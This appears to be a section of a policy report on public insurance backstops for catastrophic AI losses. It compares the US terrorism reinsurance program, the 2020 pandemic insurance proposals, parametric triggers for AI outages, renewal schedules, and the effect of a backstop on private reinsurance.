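**A duty on developers** to buy insurance won't work if it requires more cover than insurers will sell, and OpenAI reportedly found only about $300 million. If the law demanded $10 billion, a handful of insurers would decide who could build frontier AI, and they might turn everyone away. A legislature that wants that result should choose it openly. A requirement of $500 million, rising as the market grows, is more realistic. That amount would cover half a percent of a $100 billion loss, so the main benefits would be the insurer's safety checks and compensation for smaller accidents. Cover from a thinly funded insurer that the developer itself owns (a "captive") shouldn't count.

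The government can require foreign developers to show proof of insurance before they sell in the country, but a developer with no sales or assets there can ignore the requirement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to cover because an insurance policy usually lasts a year, while copies of the model may stay in use for many years and other people can remove its safeguards. The law could require domestic developers to buy several years of cover before they release a very capable open-weight model. However, it could not be enforced against a foreign laboratory that posted one online for free, and if insurance made domestic models more expensive, some customers would switch to the uninsured one.

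**A duty on insurers** avoids this problem because the victim's own policy pays, no matter who made the model. Australia's law is the best one to copy. Under a similar law for AI, the AI exclusions that insurers have been filing would have no effect in the chosen lines of insurance. A policy that covers fire would pay if an AI agent caused the fire, but a policy that doesn't cover lost data still wouldn't pay for lost data.

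Reinsurers could still exclude AI, as they excluded terrorism in 2002, so the backstop must start on the same day as the duty. Naamane expects that insurers would limit their cover or leave some markets if the American terrorism program ended, and insurers that had to provide AI cover without reinsurance would have the same reasons to leave. The duty should apply to victims' property, business interruption and cyber policies. Extending it to developers' liability policies would bring developers into the public backstop as well.

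Compulsory cover could also make businesses careless with AI. Naamane mentions a proposal to tie federal help with cyber losses to security requirements. An AI law could let insurers base deductibles and prices on how much AI a firm uses and how carefully it uses it.

An American-style offer would respect customers' choice, but it would probably leave large gaps in coverage. A warehouse owner knows roughly how likely a terrorist attack on the building is, but a manufacturer may not know which AI models its suppliers, bank and power company depend on. It then can't judge what it would give up by refusing cover.

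**A surcharge on property policies** would be the easiest to collect. Setting it at 1% of American commercial property premiums would raise about $1.1 billion a year. But a farm that uses no AI would pay the same rate as a bank that depends on it, and a developer that spent $50 million a year insuring its data centers would pay only $500,000. The Spanish surcharge is easier to defend because almost every customer faces at least one of the many dangers it covers. An AI surcharge would be fairer if it also paid for very large cyber losses from other causes.

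The duty on insurers is the best of the three for compensating businesses, and a modest duty on developers would add the incentive it lacks. Neither would reliably compensate an injured person who has no insurance and can't identify a developer to sue. WTW reports that a Belgian law of May 2024 entitles everyone who suffers bodily injury in a terrorist attack to full compensation, even if no policy covers them. Insurers handle the claims, and the national terrorism pool finances them. The scheme can pay up to €1.7 billion for a year's attacks, of which the state guarantees the last €400 million. The companion fund that an AI backstop needs for deaths and injuries could work the same way.

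## Plan for losses that strike everywhere at once: the pandemic proposals

Requiring insurers to sell cover, or businesses to buy it, doesn't give insurers enough money to pay when most businesses claim in the same month. If American insurers had sold pandemic cover widely, COVID-19 closures would have exhausted their surplus in under a year. In 2020 insurers, their customers and members of Congress proposed public schemes for the next pandemic, disagreeing mainly about whether insurers should bear any of the loss. Congress enacted none of these schemes, but they are the nearest model for an AI catastrophe that costs $1 trillion or more.

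### Five American plans

Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act in May 2020 and modeled it on the terrorism program. Three insurance trade associations, including APCIA, proposed the Business Continuity Protection Program, under which the government would bear the whole basic loss. The insurer Chubb proposed a two-part plan that would have given insurers a small, capped share of the losses.

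The terms below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (2020), Chubb's term sheet in Fielding's *Chubb Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020), and *Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms*, an unsigned comparison on the Treasury's website.

| | Maloney bill | Associations' plan | Chubb, small firms | Chubb, large firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
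| Trigger | Federal health emergency, certified by the health secretary, with over $250 million of insured losses | President declares a viral emergency at a governor's request, and the closure applies to that type of business | Federal disease agency's criteria, a declared emergency and a lockdown | The same |
| Buyer | Any business whose insurer has joined | Any business or nonprofit | Up to 500 employees | More than 500 employees |
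| Benefit | Same terms as the ordinary business interruption policy | Up to 80% of payroll, benefits and expenses for three months | Three months' payroll, plus operating costs in some trades | Up to three months' expenses, at most $50 million |
| Insurers' share | A deductible of 5% of premiums, then 5% of further losses | None | 6% of the first $250 billion, rising to 12% over 20 years | 5% of the first $300 billion, rising to 10% over ten years |
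| Federal share | 95% above the deductible | 100% | The rest | The rest |
| Cap | $750 billion a year | None | $750 billion | $400 billion |
| Administrator | Treasury | Treasury | Treasury | Treasury, through a public reinsurer |

The Maloney bill is much more generous to insurers than the terrorism program, whose deductible and co-share are both 20 percent. Insurers could choose each year whether to join, and the Treasury would collect no surcharges afterward. The bill sets the deductible at 5 percent of an insurer's premiums for pandemic cover and its other commercial policies combined, although the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation describes it as 5 percent of premiums for pandemic cover. An insurer with $10 billion in combined premiums would have a $500 million deductible, even if it had collected only $20 million for pandemic cover.

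Under Chubb's plan, small firms would get a preset payment, and their premiums would cover only the insurers' share of the risk, so the government would receive nothing for taking the rest. Large firms would have to prove their losses and would also pay a market price for the government's share. Fielding expected about 90 percent of small firms to buy coverage, but only about 30 percent of large ones.

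The associations originally wanted the Federal Emergency Management Agency to run their program (Reger 2020, *Pandemic Business Insurance Proposals*). They later named the Treasury instead and added optional extra cover for larger businesses, on which insurers would bear 10 percent of the risk.

Two other plans would have required property insurers to offer pandemic cover, with no cap on total payouts. The Business Continuity Coalition, a group of policyholders, wanted fixed payments of up to 80 percent of three months' operating costs, falling to 50 percent for the largest firms. Insurers would keep 5 or 10 percent of the risk, or lend money to a pool that sold the cover for them. The insurer Zurich modeled its plan on federal crop insurance. For each policy, an insurer could keep 10 percent, 5 percent or none of the risk. Dixon and Morikawa report that Zurich expected the government to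 take 99 percent of the risk at first.

### One restaurant's claim

Suppose a restaurant spends $50,000 a month, including $30,000 on payroll, and the state closes all restaurants for three months. It bought the cover in time (at least 90 days ahead under the associations' plan), and every trigger is met on the first day.

| | Maloney bill | Associations' plan | Chubb, small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
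| Restaurant receives | Up to $150,000, depending on its policy | $120,000 | $90,000, or $150,000 if its trade qualifies for operating costs |
| Timing | After the insurer assesses the claim | $40,000 on days 1, 30 and 60, if the payments are equal | After a 14-day wait |
| Insurer's part of the largest payment | $7,500, once it has met its deductible | Nothing | $9,000 |
| Government's part | $142,500 | $120,000 | $141,000 |

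Dixon and Morikawa point out that the Maloney bill might pay only $60,000 instead of $150,000, because ordinary policies may exclude payroll for workers whom the firm could easily lay off and rehire. The bill also doesn't settle whether a policy that requires physical damage would have to pay at all. The other two plans avoid these disputes with a parametric trigger, which ties payment to a measured event, here an official order, instead of a proven loss.

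A parametric payment can be larger or smaller than the actual loss, a problem insurers call basis risk. If the state let the restaurant sell takeout and it earned $15,000 a month after the cost of ingredients, a $40,000 monthly payment would leave it with $55,000 to cover $50,000 of bills. A travel agency that had lost its customers because hotels were closed might get nothing, since no order had closed travel agencies. Dixon and Morikawa found no solution to either problem in the associations' plan.

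If the closure lasted six months, the restaurant would spend $300,000, but the associations' plan would still pay only $120,000.

### Whether insurers should hold any of the risk

Maloney said her bill would correct a "market failure", according to Claims Journal's *Federal PRIA Bill Officially Introduced for Biz Interruption, Event Cancellation* (2020). Business groups from the nonprofit, travel and retail sectors joined her when she announced the bill. Chubb, the insurer Farmers and the broker Marsh also disputed the associations' claim that pandemics are uninsurable. Fielding argues that a carefully built federal program would let insurers bear some of the risk, and that this "skin in the game" would give them a reason to reduce losses. Insurers could also handle the claims.

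The associations replied that a pandemic is a different kind of event from a terrorist attack. Jimi Grande, a lobbyist for one of them, said COVID-19 was "like having 9/11 every day for 60 days or 90 days", according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Back a Federal Pandemic Loss Fund But Not a Backstop* (2020). His better argument is that insurers normally charge risky businesses more and discourage them from closing, while in a pandemic a government may want exactly those businesses to close early. Dixon and Morikawa give the example of a restaurant that removes tables to slow infection. It would lose more revenue, so if premiums were based on expected loss, it would pay more for being careful.

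This is a good argument against ordinary underwriting for pandemics, but it is weaker against Chubb's plan for small firms, because the state decides when to close a restaurant and the insurer owes a preset sum. The associations' plan has a different incentive problem. A governor could close businesses in the state and request a declaration that would bring in federal money, so the President would need a firm standard for refusing such requests.

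The American Academy of Actuaries took a position between the two camps. It accepted a backstop that capped insurers' losses, with temporary, unlimited Treasury funding above the cap. But it objected to a requirement in an early draft of the Maloney bill that insurers pay the "actuarial cost" of federal reinsurance, because nobody could calculate how often pandemics would happen or what closures would cost. A new draft, dated the same day as the Academy's letter, removed the charge, which made the federal reinsurance free. The objection didn't justify making it free, because a government can set a price without claiming to know the odds, as it would have done under the associations' plan.

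Each side also had money at stake. The associations' members would have earned fees for selling and administering the cover without bearing any of the basic loss, and Chubb would have collected premiums for a share of the risk capped at a known limit.

### Two assessments of the plans

Dixon and Morikawa modeled simplified versions of the three main plans. The table shows the yearly premium for an average firm and the share of firms that would buy coverage. In the first four rows, insurers set prices as though a pandemic will occur every five years, and in the last row, every thirty years.

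| | Associations' plan | Chubb | Maloney bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium, small and medium firms | $442 | $1,060 | $1,630 |
| Share that buy | 65% | 42% | 32% |
| Premium, large firms | $160,000 | $6.86 million | $700,000 |
| Share that buy | 65% | 10% | 32% |
| Premium, small and medium firms, thirty-year assumption | $442 | $389 | $502 |

The associations' plan does best on price and take-up because the government needs no private capital and can spread the cost over many years. It also costs the government the most. APCIA helped fund the study and co-sponsored the plan, but almost any model would likely produce the same result, since free public capital is cheaper than private capital.

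The assumption about frequency matters more. Dixon and Morikawa consider the five-year figures most relevant just after a law passes, if the law covers COVID-19 and its variants. Chubb's plan excluded COVID-19, so the thirty-year figures are probably fairer to it. In those figures, its premium for small firms is the lowest of the three.

None of the plans would replace much of the loss from a long pandemic. If 65 percent of firms bought the associations' cover and every firm closed for a year, the payments would cover about 13 percent of all firms' payroll and expenses (65 percent of firms, times 80 percent of costs, times three months out of twelve). Fewer than 65 percent may buy it. Dixon and Morikawa suggest that some firms would refuse to pay because they remember the government's free relief in 2020.

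The Committee's main criticism of the Maloney bill was that too few insurers would join. It estimated, using too low a deductible, that insurers would have to bear at least $37.75 billion of a $750 billion loss. The comparison on the Treasury website puts the deductible at up to $10 billion for the whole industry, which raises the insurers' share to about $47 billion. The industry could have paid that, since it was about 5 percent of insurers' surplus in June 2020. But a pandemic that lasted into a second calendar year would bring a second deductible. Businesses that wanted pandemic cover would also move to the few insurers that offered it, so those insurers would carry far more than their normal share.

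Compulsory participation might lead insurers to stop selling business interruption cover altogether, including for fires and storms, an objection the Committee raises to Chubb's small-business plan. The Committee also doubts that a government would enforce Chubb's rule for firms that declined cover, which it reads as barring them from other federal pandemic relief. During a lockdown, voters would probably care more about whether a restaurant survived than about its owner's earlier decision to decline cover.

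The Committee preferred a modest version of the associations' plan, with automatic payments for a short period. Congress would use that time to design further relief for that particular pandemic.

### What Congress did instead

The Maloney bill never left the House Financial Services Committee, and all 30 of its sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (2020). Republicans didn't support the associations' plan either. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Republican on the committee, told Bloomberg Law that both proposals needed a lot of work before Congress could take them seriously, and he doubted any insurer could price the risk. Howard Kunreuther, an insurance scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Maloney's bill assigned too much of the loss to the government and the associations' plan assigned too little to insurers. He wanted private reinsurance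 to pay before the government did.

The emergency relief also made a permanent scheme less urgent. The Paycheck Protection Program gave firms with fewer than 500 employees loans they didn't have to repay if they spent the money on payroll and certain other costs. It had disbursed $762 billion by April 18, 2021, according to the Committee. The Federal Reserve's Main Street program lent another $16.5 billion to firms with up to 15,000 employees. For comparison, the Committee estimates that the associations' plan would have cost between $612 billion and about $1 trillion if every small firm had bought it and closed for three months.

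Since the totals are similar, the case for insurance depends on what a government gains by arranging the payments in advance. Unlike with direct relief, firms would know beforehand what they would get, and lenders could rely on it. Premiums would also recover some of the cost. But Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program quickly, so the Committee thinks insurance might be only modestly faster. Direct relief can also reach firms that never bought a policy, and legislators can extend it if closures last longer than three months.

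Maloney tried again in November 2021. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2021* (2021) would have required insurers to participate and removed the deductible, so that the government paid 95 percent of losses from the first dollar. It also included a parametric policy, an idea taken from the policyholders' proposal, which would pay part of a firm's payroll and fixed costs for 180 days once the state or local government closed its type of business. The reinsurance would be free for at least five years, after which the Treasury could charge enough to recover its costs over time. Congress didn't pass this bill either.

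### Britain's film and events schemes

Britain ran narrower schemes during the pandemic. In 2020 the government set aside £500 million to compensate film and television productions that COVID-19 interrupted or stopped. Insurers were excluding the disease, and producers couldn't raise money for an uninsured shoot. In 2021 the government agreed to reinsure up to about £750 million of cover for live events. Those policies paid out if new restrictions made an event illegal, but not if it sold too few tickets.

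Both schemes addressed how to restart work during a catastrophe, a problem the American plans mostly ignored. They are too small to be a model for a trillion-dollar loss. But after an AI catastrophe, insurers might exclude AI everywhere within months, and a government could use the same method for the few industries that can't operate without cover. Such a scheme would need a fixed budget and a closing date, because the danger would be known by then and the firms most likely to claim would apply first.

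### When the state pays more than 90 percent

In a $100 billion terrorist attack like Event B, the Treasury would initially pay 56 percent of the insured loss. The pandemic plans would have left the government with almost all of it:

| Plan, at its full capacity | Total | Insurers pay | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloney bill, if every insurer joined | $750 billion | About $47 billion | 94% |
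| Chubb, both parts, first year | $1.15 trillion | $30 billion | 97% |
| Chubb, both parts, from year 20 | $1.15 trillion | $60 billion | 95% |
| Associations' basic plan | No limit | Nothing | 100% |

At these shares, insurers mainly pass the government's money to customers. They can't pay the government's share themselves and wait to be reimbursed. Under Chubb's small-business plan, that share could reach $735 billion in the first year, nearly as much as insurers' whole surplus. Chubb therefore proposed a Treasury-guaranteed line of credit from which insurers would draw the government's share as they paid claims.

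A small private share also does little to control fraud. If a restaurant overstates its loss by $20,000, an insurer with a 5 percent share loses $1,000. If checking the claim would cost $1,500 (an assumed figure), the insurer saves money by paying without checking. The government would have to do the checking, probably against tax returns, as several of the plans proposed. The Committee similarly concluded about Chubb's plan that when insurers' share is trivial, the program may add little to what the government would do anyway.

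A government planning for an AI loss of $1 trillion or more should therefore not spend years negotiating a private share of 3 or 5 percent. It could pay insurers a fee to enroll firms and deliver payments, and compare their cost and speed with those of banks or the tax agency. Insurers may do better for businesses they already cover, but they have no records of firms without policies. The Committee's two stages suit AI at least as well as pandemics, because legislators know even less about what an AI catastrophe will look like. Automatic payments for a month or two would keep firms in business while investigators found out what had happened and Congress decided what else to pay.

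If a developer caused the catastrophe, the government should be able to recover both relief and reinsurance payments from that developer. Otherwise, whether the developer owed anything would depend on which type of payment the government had used.

### A parametric trigger for an AI outage

For an engineered pandemic, the scheme could use the same closure orders as the 2020 plans. An outage of a widely used AI model needs a different measurement, which none of the pandemic plans offers, though their problems suggest what to look for.

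| Possible measurement | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test requests to a listed provider, with most of them failing for 48 hours | A service that has stopped | A service that still answers but gives wrong answers |
| A regulator's order to take a model offline | A shutdown for safety reasons | A technical failure or an attack |
| Card payments or hospital admissions far below normal | Serious harm, whatever the cause | Slow or scattered losses |
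| Reports from a fixed sample of businesses | Indirect effects through suppliers | Anything that firms fail to trace to AI |

The best starting point is test requests, which an outside body could send every minute from several cities. It could publish the results, so insurers and customers would know within two days whether the scheme had opened. The provider's own status page wouldn't be reliable enough, because a provider that might have to repay the government would have a reason to report a serious failure as a slowdown. It would also have a reason to keep just enough of the service running to stay below the threshold.

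An order to take a model offline is easier to verify, but if each order committed the Treasury to billions of dollars of payments, a regulator might leave a dangerous model running. Payments would have to depend on the outage, whoever caused it, so that the order itself didn't trigger a separate payment.

Basis risk would be larger than it was for restaurants. A closure order stops every restaurant dining room in a state, but firms differ greatly in how much they depend on a model. Suppose a policy pays every firm that subscribes to a listed provider $5,000 for each day of an outage after the second. If the service fails for seven days, each subscriber gets $25,000, regardless of its losses.

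- A call center that runs on the model loses $60,000 and is still $35,000 short.
- An accounting firm switches to another provider within an hour. It loses $500 and makes a profit of $24,500.
- A dental clinic has no subscription, but its booking company does. The clinic loses $15,000 and gets nothing.

The policyholders' plan of 2020 contains a partial remedy, because it required firms to certify that they had lost at least 25 percent of their revenue. An AI scheme could pay a first installment to any firm that certified such a loss, subscriber or not, and settle the final amount later against tax records. The accounting firm would then get nothing, and the clinic could qualify. The government would have to audit a sample of the claims, and some firms would lie about their losses or misjudge them in the first week.

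Uptime measurements cannot capture losses from a model that stays online but makes bad decisions for months, so firms would have to prove those losses through ordinary claims.

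## Renew the program and reduce the state's share

The 2002 law set up the terrorism program as a temporary measure to give the private market time to stabilize, set to expire after three years. Congress has since extended it four times, and both chambers have now voted to keep it until the end of 2034. Congress never created a pandemic backstop, so it has never had to decide when to end one.

### What each renewal changed

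The terms below come mainly from Webel. The last column applies each law's final-year terms to Event B, the invented $100 billion attack, with the affected insurers' premiums held constant.

| Law | Expires at the end of | Trigger | Deductible (share of premiums) | Federal share above the deductible | Recoupment rate | Treasury's initial payment on Event B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2005 | None | 7%, then 10%, then 15% | 90% | 100% | $69.8 billion |
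| 2005 | 2007 | $50 million, then $100 million | 17.5%, then 20% | 90%, then 85% | 100% | $59.5 billion |
| 2007 | 2014 | $100 million | 20% | 85% | 133% | $59.5 billion |
| 2015 | 2020 | Rises to $200 million | 20% | Falls to 80% | 140% | $56 billion |
| 2019 | 2027 | $200 million | 20% | 80% | 140% | $56 billion |
| 2026 bills | 2034 | $200 million | 20% | 80% | 140% | $56 billion |

The 2005 renewal made insurers bear more of each loss and removed several kinds of insurance from the program, including commercial auto, burglary and most professional liability.

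In 2007 Congress expanded the program for the only time, according to the Congressional Research Service. It dropped the requirement that an attacker be acting for a foreign person or interest. Before that, insurers would have had no federal help if an American with purely domestic aims had blown up an office tower, although the damage would have been the same. The Bush administration opposed proposals to expand the program. After the change, insurers no longer had to wait while investigators looked for a foreign connection. They would have to wait again under an AI law that covered only foreign attackers.

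Under a schedule in the 2015 renewal, the trigger rose by $20 million and the federal share fell by one percentage point each year from 2016 to 2020, without another vote. The 2019 renewal made no substantive changes except to the dates. President Trump signed it on December 20, 2019, as part of a large spending law, according to the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism's *President Trump Signs Legislation to Reauthorize TRIA Through 2027* (2019). The program would otherwise have expired a year later.

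### Twelve days without a backstop

Congress missed the deadline once. The program expired on December 31, 2014, and President Obama signed the renewal on January 12, 2015.

Insurers' duty to offer terrorism cover applied only while the program existed, so it lapsed with the program. Some policies also contained conditional exclusions, which remove terrorism cover if the federal program ends. It is unclear how many took effect. Insurers couldn't exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, so they carried that risk without federal reinsurance.

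In the Office of Senator Kennedy's *Kennedy, McCormick, bipartisan colleagues introduce bill to extend terrorism risk insurance program*, the senators behind the 2026 bill claim that terrorism cover "effectively became unavailable" during the lapse. They were arguing for their own bill, and the claim is too strong, because workers' compensation and any policy without a conditional exclusion still covered terrorism. It may be closer to the truth for businesses trying to buy new cover that week. Webel's history of the program, written for Congress, records no damage from the lapse.

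No attack occurred during the 12-day gap, and it was too short to show whether a longer gap would stop construction. Many lenders and insurers probably expected a quick renewal and waited. Official evidence on the program's wider benefits is also weaker than the industry's claims. Jimi Grande, the insurers' lobbyist, credits the backstop with making virtually every large development possible, according to Carrier Management (2026). Webel cites a 2005 Congressional Budget Office finding that the program seemed to have had little measurable effect on office construction or construction jobs, though the agency cautioned that other economic changes could have hidden a benefit.

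An expiry date can cause problems long before it arrives. A one-year policy that begins in July 2027 will run six months past the program's current end. The insurer has to decide whether to exclude terrorism for those six months, charge more, or trust Congress to renew the program. Hemenway reports that insurers and their customers were already negotiating such policies in September 2026, which is why the industry wanted an early renewal.

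### Where the 2026 renewal stands

The House passed its bill on June 29, 2026, by 373 votes to 15. The Senate Banking Committee approved a different bill by 24 to 0 on September 17, and the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent on September 28. Hemenway's *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 2037, but the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, sets it at 2034.

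The two chambers agree on that date and on new deadlines for recoupment. They disagree about certification, which the Senate would not change. The House also relaxed its own 90-day limit before the vote, so that the Secretary can extend a review up to a year after the damage if there isn't enough information to decide. APPA, the trade association for publicly owned electric utilities, says the Treasury asked for more flexibility. The change greatly reduces the risk that insurers would lose the backstop because investigators were slow to identify an attacker.

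No compromise or signed law seems to have followed by early December 2026. Senators had also offered their bill as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, which gave supporters another route. Unfinished bills die when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and would have to start again with almost a year left before the program expired.

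### Did the expiry dates work?

On a favorable reading, having to renew the program let Congress shift more risk to insurers each time. The Treasury would have paid $80.6 billion of Event B under the 2003 terms, and would pay $56 billion now. Private cover grew while the deductible was rising. The broker Marsh found that 27 percent of its clients bought terrorism insurance in 2003, 58 percent in 2005 and 62 percent in 2017. Another broker, Aon, found that the median price fell from more than 7 percent of the property premium in 2003 to about 3 percent a decade later. The absence of a large attack helped, and the higher deductibles didn't cause either change, but insurers and their customers clearly tolerated them.

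Expiry dates explain only part of the $24.6 billion reduction, however. The rising deductible that Congress had scheduled in the original law accounted for $10.8 billion. The 2005 renewal contributed about $10.3 billion and the 2015 renewal $3.5 billion. The renewals of 2007 and 2019 didn't reduce the Treasury's initial payment.

The less favorable reading is that a temporary program has become permanent. If either 2026 bill becomes law, the trigger, deductible and federal share will stay at their 2020 levels for 15 years. Insurers could probably bear more of the losses. According to Webel, the surplus of American property and casualty insurers rose from $409 billion at the start of 2002, adjusted for inflation, to $887 billion at the end of 2020. President Obama's budgets proposed scaling the program back, and the first Trump administration said it was evaluating ways to reduce taxpayers'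 exposure but didn't press for a specific one. Congress adopted no such change in 2019. Legis1 reports that Representative John Rose wants to return the program to its original aim of restoring private responsibility for the risk.

One part of the formula did keep tightening after 2020, because the aggregate retention rises automatically with commercial premiums.

The second reading better fits the program since 2015. Once the scheduled increases ran out, the expiry date mainly gave Congress an occasion to vote for another extension. Insurers, developers and lenders benefit from the backstop and lobby together for it. Taxpayers have never had to pay a claim, so they have little reason to object.

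The United States has ended a similar program, though. After the riots of the late 1960s, insurers withdrew from many cities, and in 1968 Congress offered them federal reinsurance against riot damage. The government covered part of an insurer's losses above a deductible in return for a premium. Private reinsurers eventually came back, and the program closed in 1985. The premium may have mattered as much as the passage of time, because it gave insurers a reason to switch when a private reinsurer offered a better price. The terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance, so they have no such reason to leave.

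### A schedule for AI

Seven years is too long to leave the terms of an AI backstop unchanged. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. Nobody knows whether this growth will continue or how closely it tracks the risk of a catastrophe, but a legislature that fixed the terms today would be applying them to systems that don't exist yet.

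**A fixed expiry date** makes legislators review the program and protects taxpayers if the backstop proves unnecessary. But a sudden end would probably do more harm in AI insurance than in terrorism insurance, because insurers have already filed AI exclusions in almost every state and could start using them within weeks. Knowing this, legislators would be under pressure to renew the program on whatever terms could pass.

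A gradual ending would make the deadline more credible. The state could keep reinsuring every policy sold before the expiry date until that policy ended, which would remove most of the uncertainty about policies that run past the date. For new policies, its share could fall from 80 percent to 60, 40 and 20 percent over three years and then to zero. If legislators failed to agree on renewal, insurers would have time to find private reinsurance, and the program's supporters couldn't warn that all cover would end at once.

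**Automatic yearly rises in the retention** have the best record, because they account for most of what the American program achieved. The table uses an insurer with $1 billion of surplus and the illustrative terms proposed earlier, a deductible of 10 percent of surplus and a limit on the insurer's total payments of 15 percent of surplus. It compares these terms with those that would apply after the deductible and the limit had each risen by one percentage point a year for five years. The co-share stays at 20 percent until the insurer reaches the limit.

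| AI claims against the insurer | First year | After five rises |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Insurer $120 million, state $80 million | Insurer $160 million, state $40 million |
| $1 billion | Insurer $150 million, state $850 million | Insurer $200 million, state $800 million |

The increases halve the state's payment on the smaller loss but barely change it on the larger one. That is appropriate if private insurers are learning to cover ordinary AI failures but still can't cover a catastrophe.

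Raising the deductible on a fixed yearly schedule could drive insurers out of the market if AI losses grow faster than insurers' capital. The law should therefore skip a year's rise after a large AI loss, or when insurers' reports show that the amount of AI cover on sale has fallen. Insurers could try to avoid a rise by selling less, so an independent regulator should have to confirm that the shortage is real.

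**Reviews triggered by specified changes in capability** would respond to the risk most directly. The law could require a review within 60 days if, for example, outside testers found that a model could disable a simulated power grid without human help, or if a developer withheld a model because of the damage it could cause, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Reviewers would check whether insurers were still pricing the risk sensibly and whether the state was reinsuring risks it hadn't intended to cover.

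The outcome can't be automatic, because a more capable model might justify a larger or smaller state share. If insurers stopped selling cover, the state might need to take a larger share for a while. If they kept selling it cheaply because taxpayers bore the worst losses, the state should take a smaller share or charge more. If defensive tools improved as quickly as the means of attack, nothing would need to change.

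Capability is also hard to measure fairly. A developer that expected a higher charge might test its model less thoroughly or delay publishing the results, so testers outside the company should run the tests. The body that conducts the reviews should also be able to replace a threshold if every new model exceeds it, since it would no longer distinguish between them.

Legislatures are too slow to carry out these reviews themselves. A House committee approved its renewal bill in January 2026, but the House didn't pass it until late June, and the Senate didn't pass its own until late September. The chambers then still had to reconcile the two bills, even though both mostly change dates. An AI law could instead set upper and lower limits for the deductible, the state's share and any charge for the cover, and let a public body choose values within those limits. The Treasury calculates the aggregate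 retention each year, which is a modest precedent, although it follows a formula and leaves officials much less discretion.

New terms should apply only to policies sold or renewed after the decision, because an insurer can't reprice a policy it has already sold. With one-year policies, a change would take a year to reach every customer. In a sudden danger, such as the theft of a very capable model, the public body could immediately stop reinsuring new policies. This suspension would end after a few months unless legislators extended it.

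An AI backstop needs all three methods, which serve different purposes. Yearly rises should be the default, because they reduce the state's share without a new vote. Capability reviews would correct the terms if the schedule proved wrong. An expiry date after about five years would make legislators decide whether to keep the program, and the gradual ending would let them choose not to renew it.

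## Check whether the backstop displaces private reinsurance

Raising insurers' retentions every year works only if private reinsurers sell cover for the losses that the state stops paying. Free or cheap public cover may drive those reinsurers away (economists call this crowding out), because no company can compete with a government that charges nothing. But a backstop may also increase private capacity, the amount of cover that companies will sell, because insurers and reinsurers may risk more of their own money once the government has taken on the worst losses.

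### One backstop, two possible effects

Suppose the owner of a $1 billion office tower wants terrorism insurance. An insurer will risk $100 million of its own money, and reinsurers will cover the next $300 million. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Cover the owner buys | Insurer risks | Reinsurers risk | State risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop, lender accepts partial cover | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million | Nothing |
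| No backstop, lender insists on full cover | None | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Free backstop above $100 million | $1 billion | $100 million | Nothing | $900 million |
| Free backstop above $400 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $600 million |

A backstop's effect on private reinsurance depends on where the public cover starts and on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe once the backstop exists. If the lender would have accepted partial cover, a free backstop that starts at $100 million displaces $300 million of private reinsurance. If the lender would have insisted on full cover, a backstop that starts at $400 million brings in $400 million of private money that nobody would otherwise have risked.

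In October 2001, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) warned in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks* that too much public insurance would make the private response to the risk too small, and that too little would make that response excessive. Finding the right amount would be a matter of judgment, because nobody knew the true risk.

### What American reinsurers still sell

The Treasury pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above its deductible and charges nothing in advance. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks* (Torregrosa 2007), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) paper, estimated that the government would have had to charge about $850 million a year in 2006 and 2007 just to cover its expected payments. A private reinsurer selling the same cover would have had to charge that much plus the cost of its capital. CBO concluded in 2015 that reinsurers can't compete effectively with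 the free cover. They are left to compete for the losses that insurers keep, according to Artemis' *Federal subsidies limit alternatives role in terrorism reinsurance*.

They do sell reinsurance for those losses. The Federal Insurance Office gives these figures, which leave out captive insurers from 2022 onward:

| Year | Private terrorism reinsurance | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $4–6 billion | Estimated capacity |
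| 2006 | $6–8 billion | Estimated capacity |
| 2014 | $6–8 billion | Estimated capacity |
| 2022 | $74.6 billion | Cover that insurers reported buying |
| 2023 | $76.6 billion | Cover that insurers reported buying |

The tenfold jump after 2014 exaggerates the growth, because the Treasury changed its method. The early figures are official estimates of how much reinsurance the market could supply, but since 2016 the Treasury has asked insurers how much they bought. The newer figures also add up what each insurer could claim after an attack that hit it hard. About 74 percent of the 2023 total, or $57 billion, applied to insurers' 20 percent co-share. Because the program is capped at $100 billion a year, all insurers' co-shares together must total less than $20 billion in a year, so no single attack could use most of the $57 billion.

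Even so, the Federal Insurance Office finds that private capacity has improved significantly since 2001. The reinsurers' trade association told it that this capacity depends on the federal program, which limits reinsurers' exposure to the most extreme losses. But the association's members have an interest in keeping the program, and terrorism cover may have grown because the whole reinsurance business did. Reinsurers' total capital grew by nearly 85 percent between 2014 and 2025, to about $805 billion, and many reinsurers include terrorism in contracts that insurers buy mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes.

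### Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks

The program also reinsures losses from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks if the underlying policy covers them. Most property policies exclude at least some of these losses. Private reinsurers sell far less cover for them than for bombs and shootings, and much of the property cover they sell goes to captives.

Free federal cover can't explain why reinsurers avoid nerve agent attacks more than truck bombs, because its terms are the same for both. A likelier reason is that a single nerve agent release could cause property, injury and business claims across a whole city, and nobody has enough data to estimate the odds. The Congressional Budget Office expected reinsurers to keep refusing to cover such attacks even if the federal program ended.

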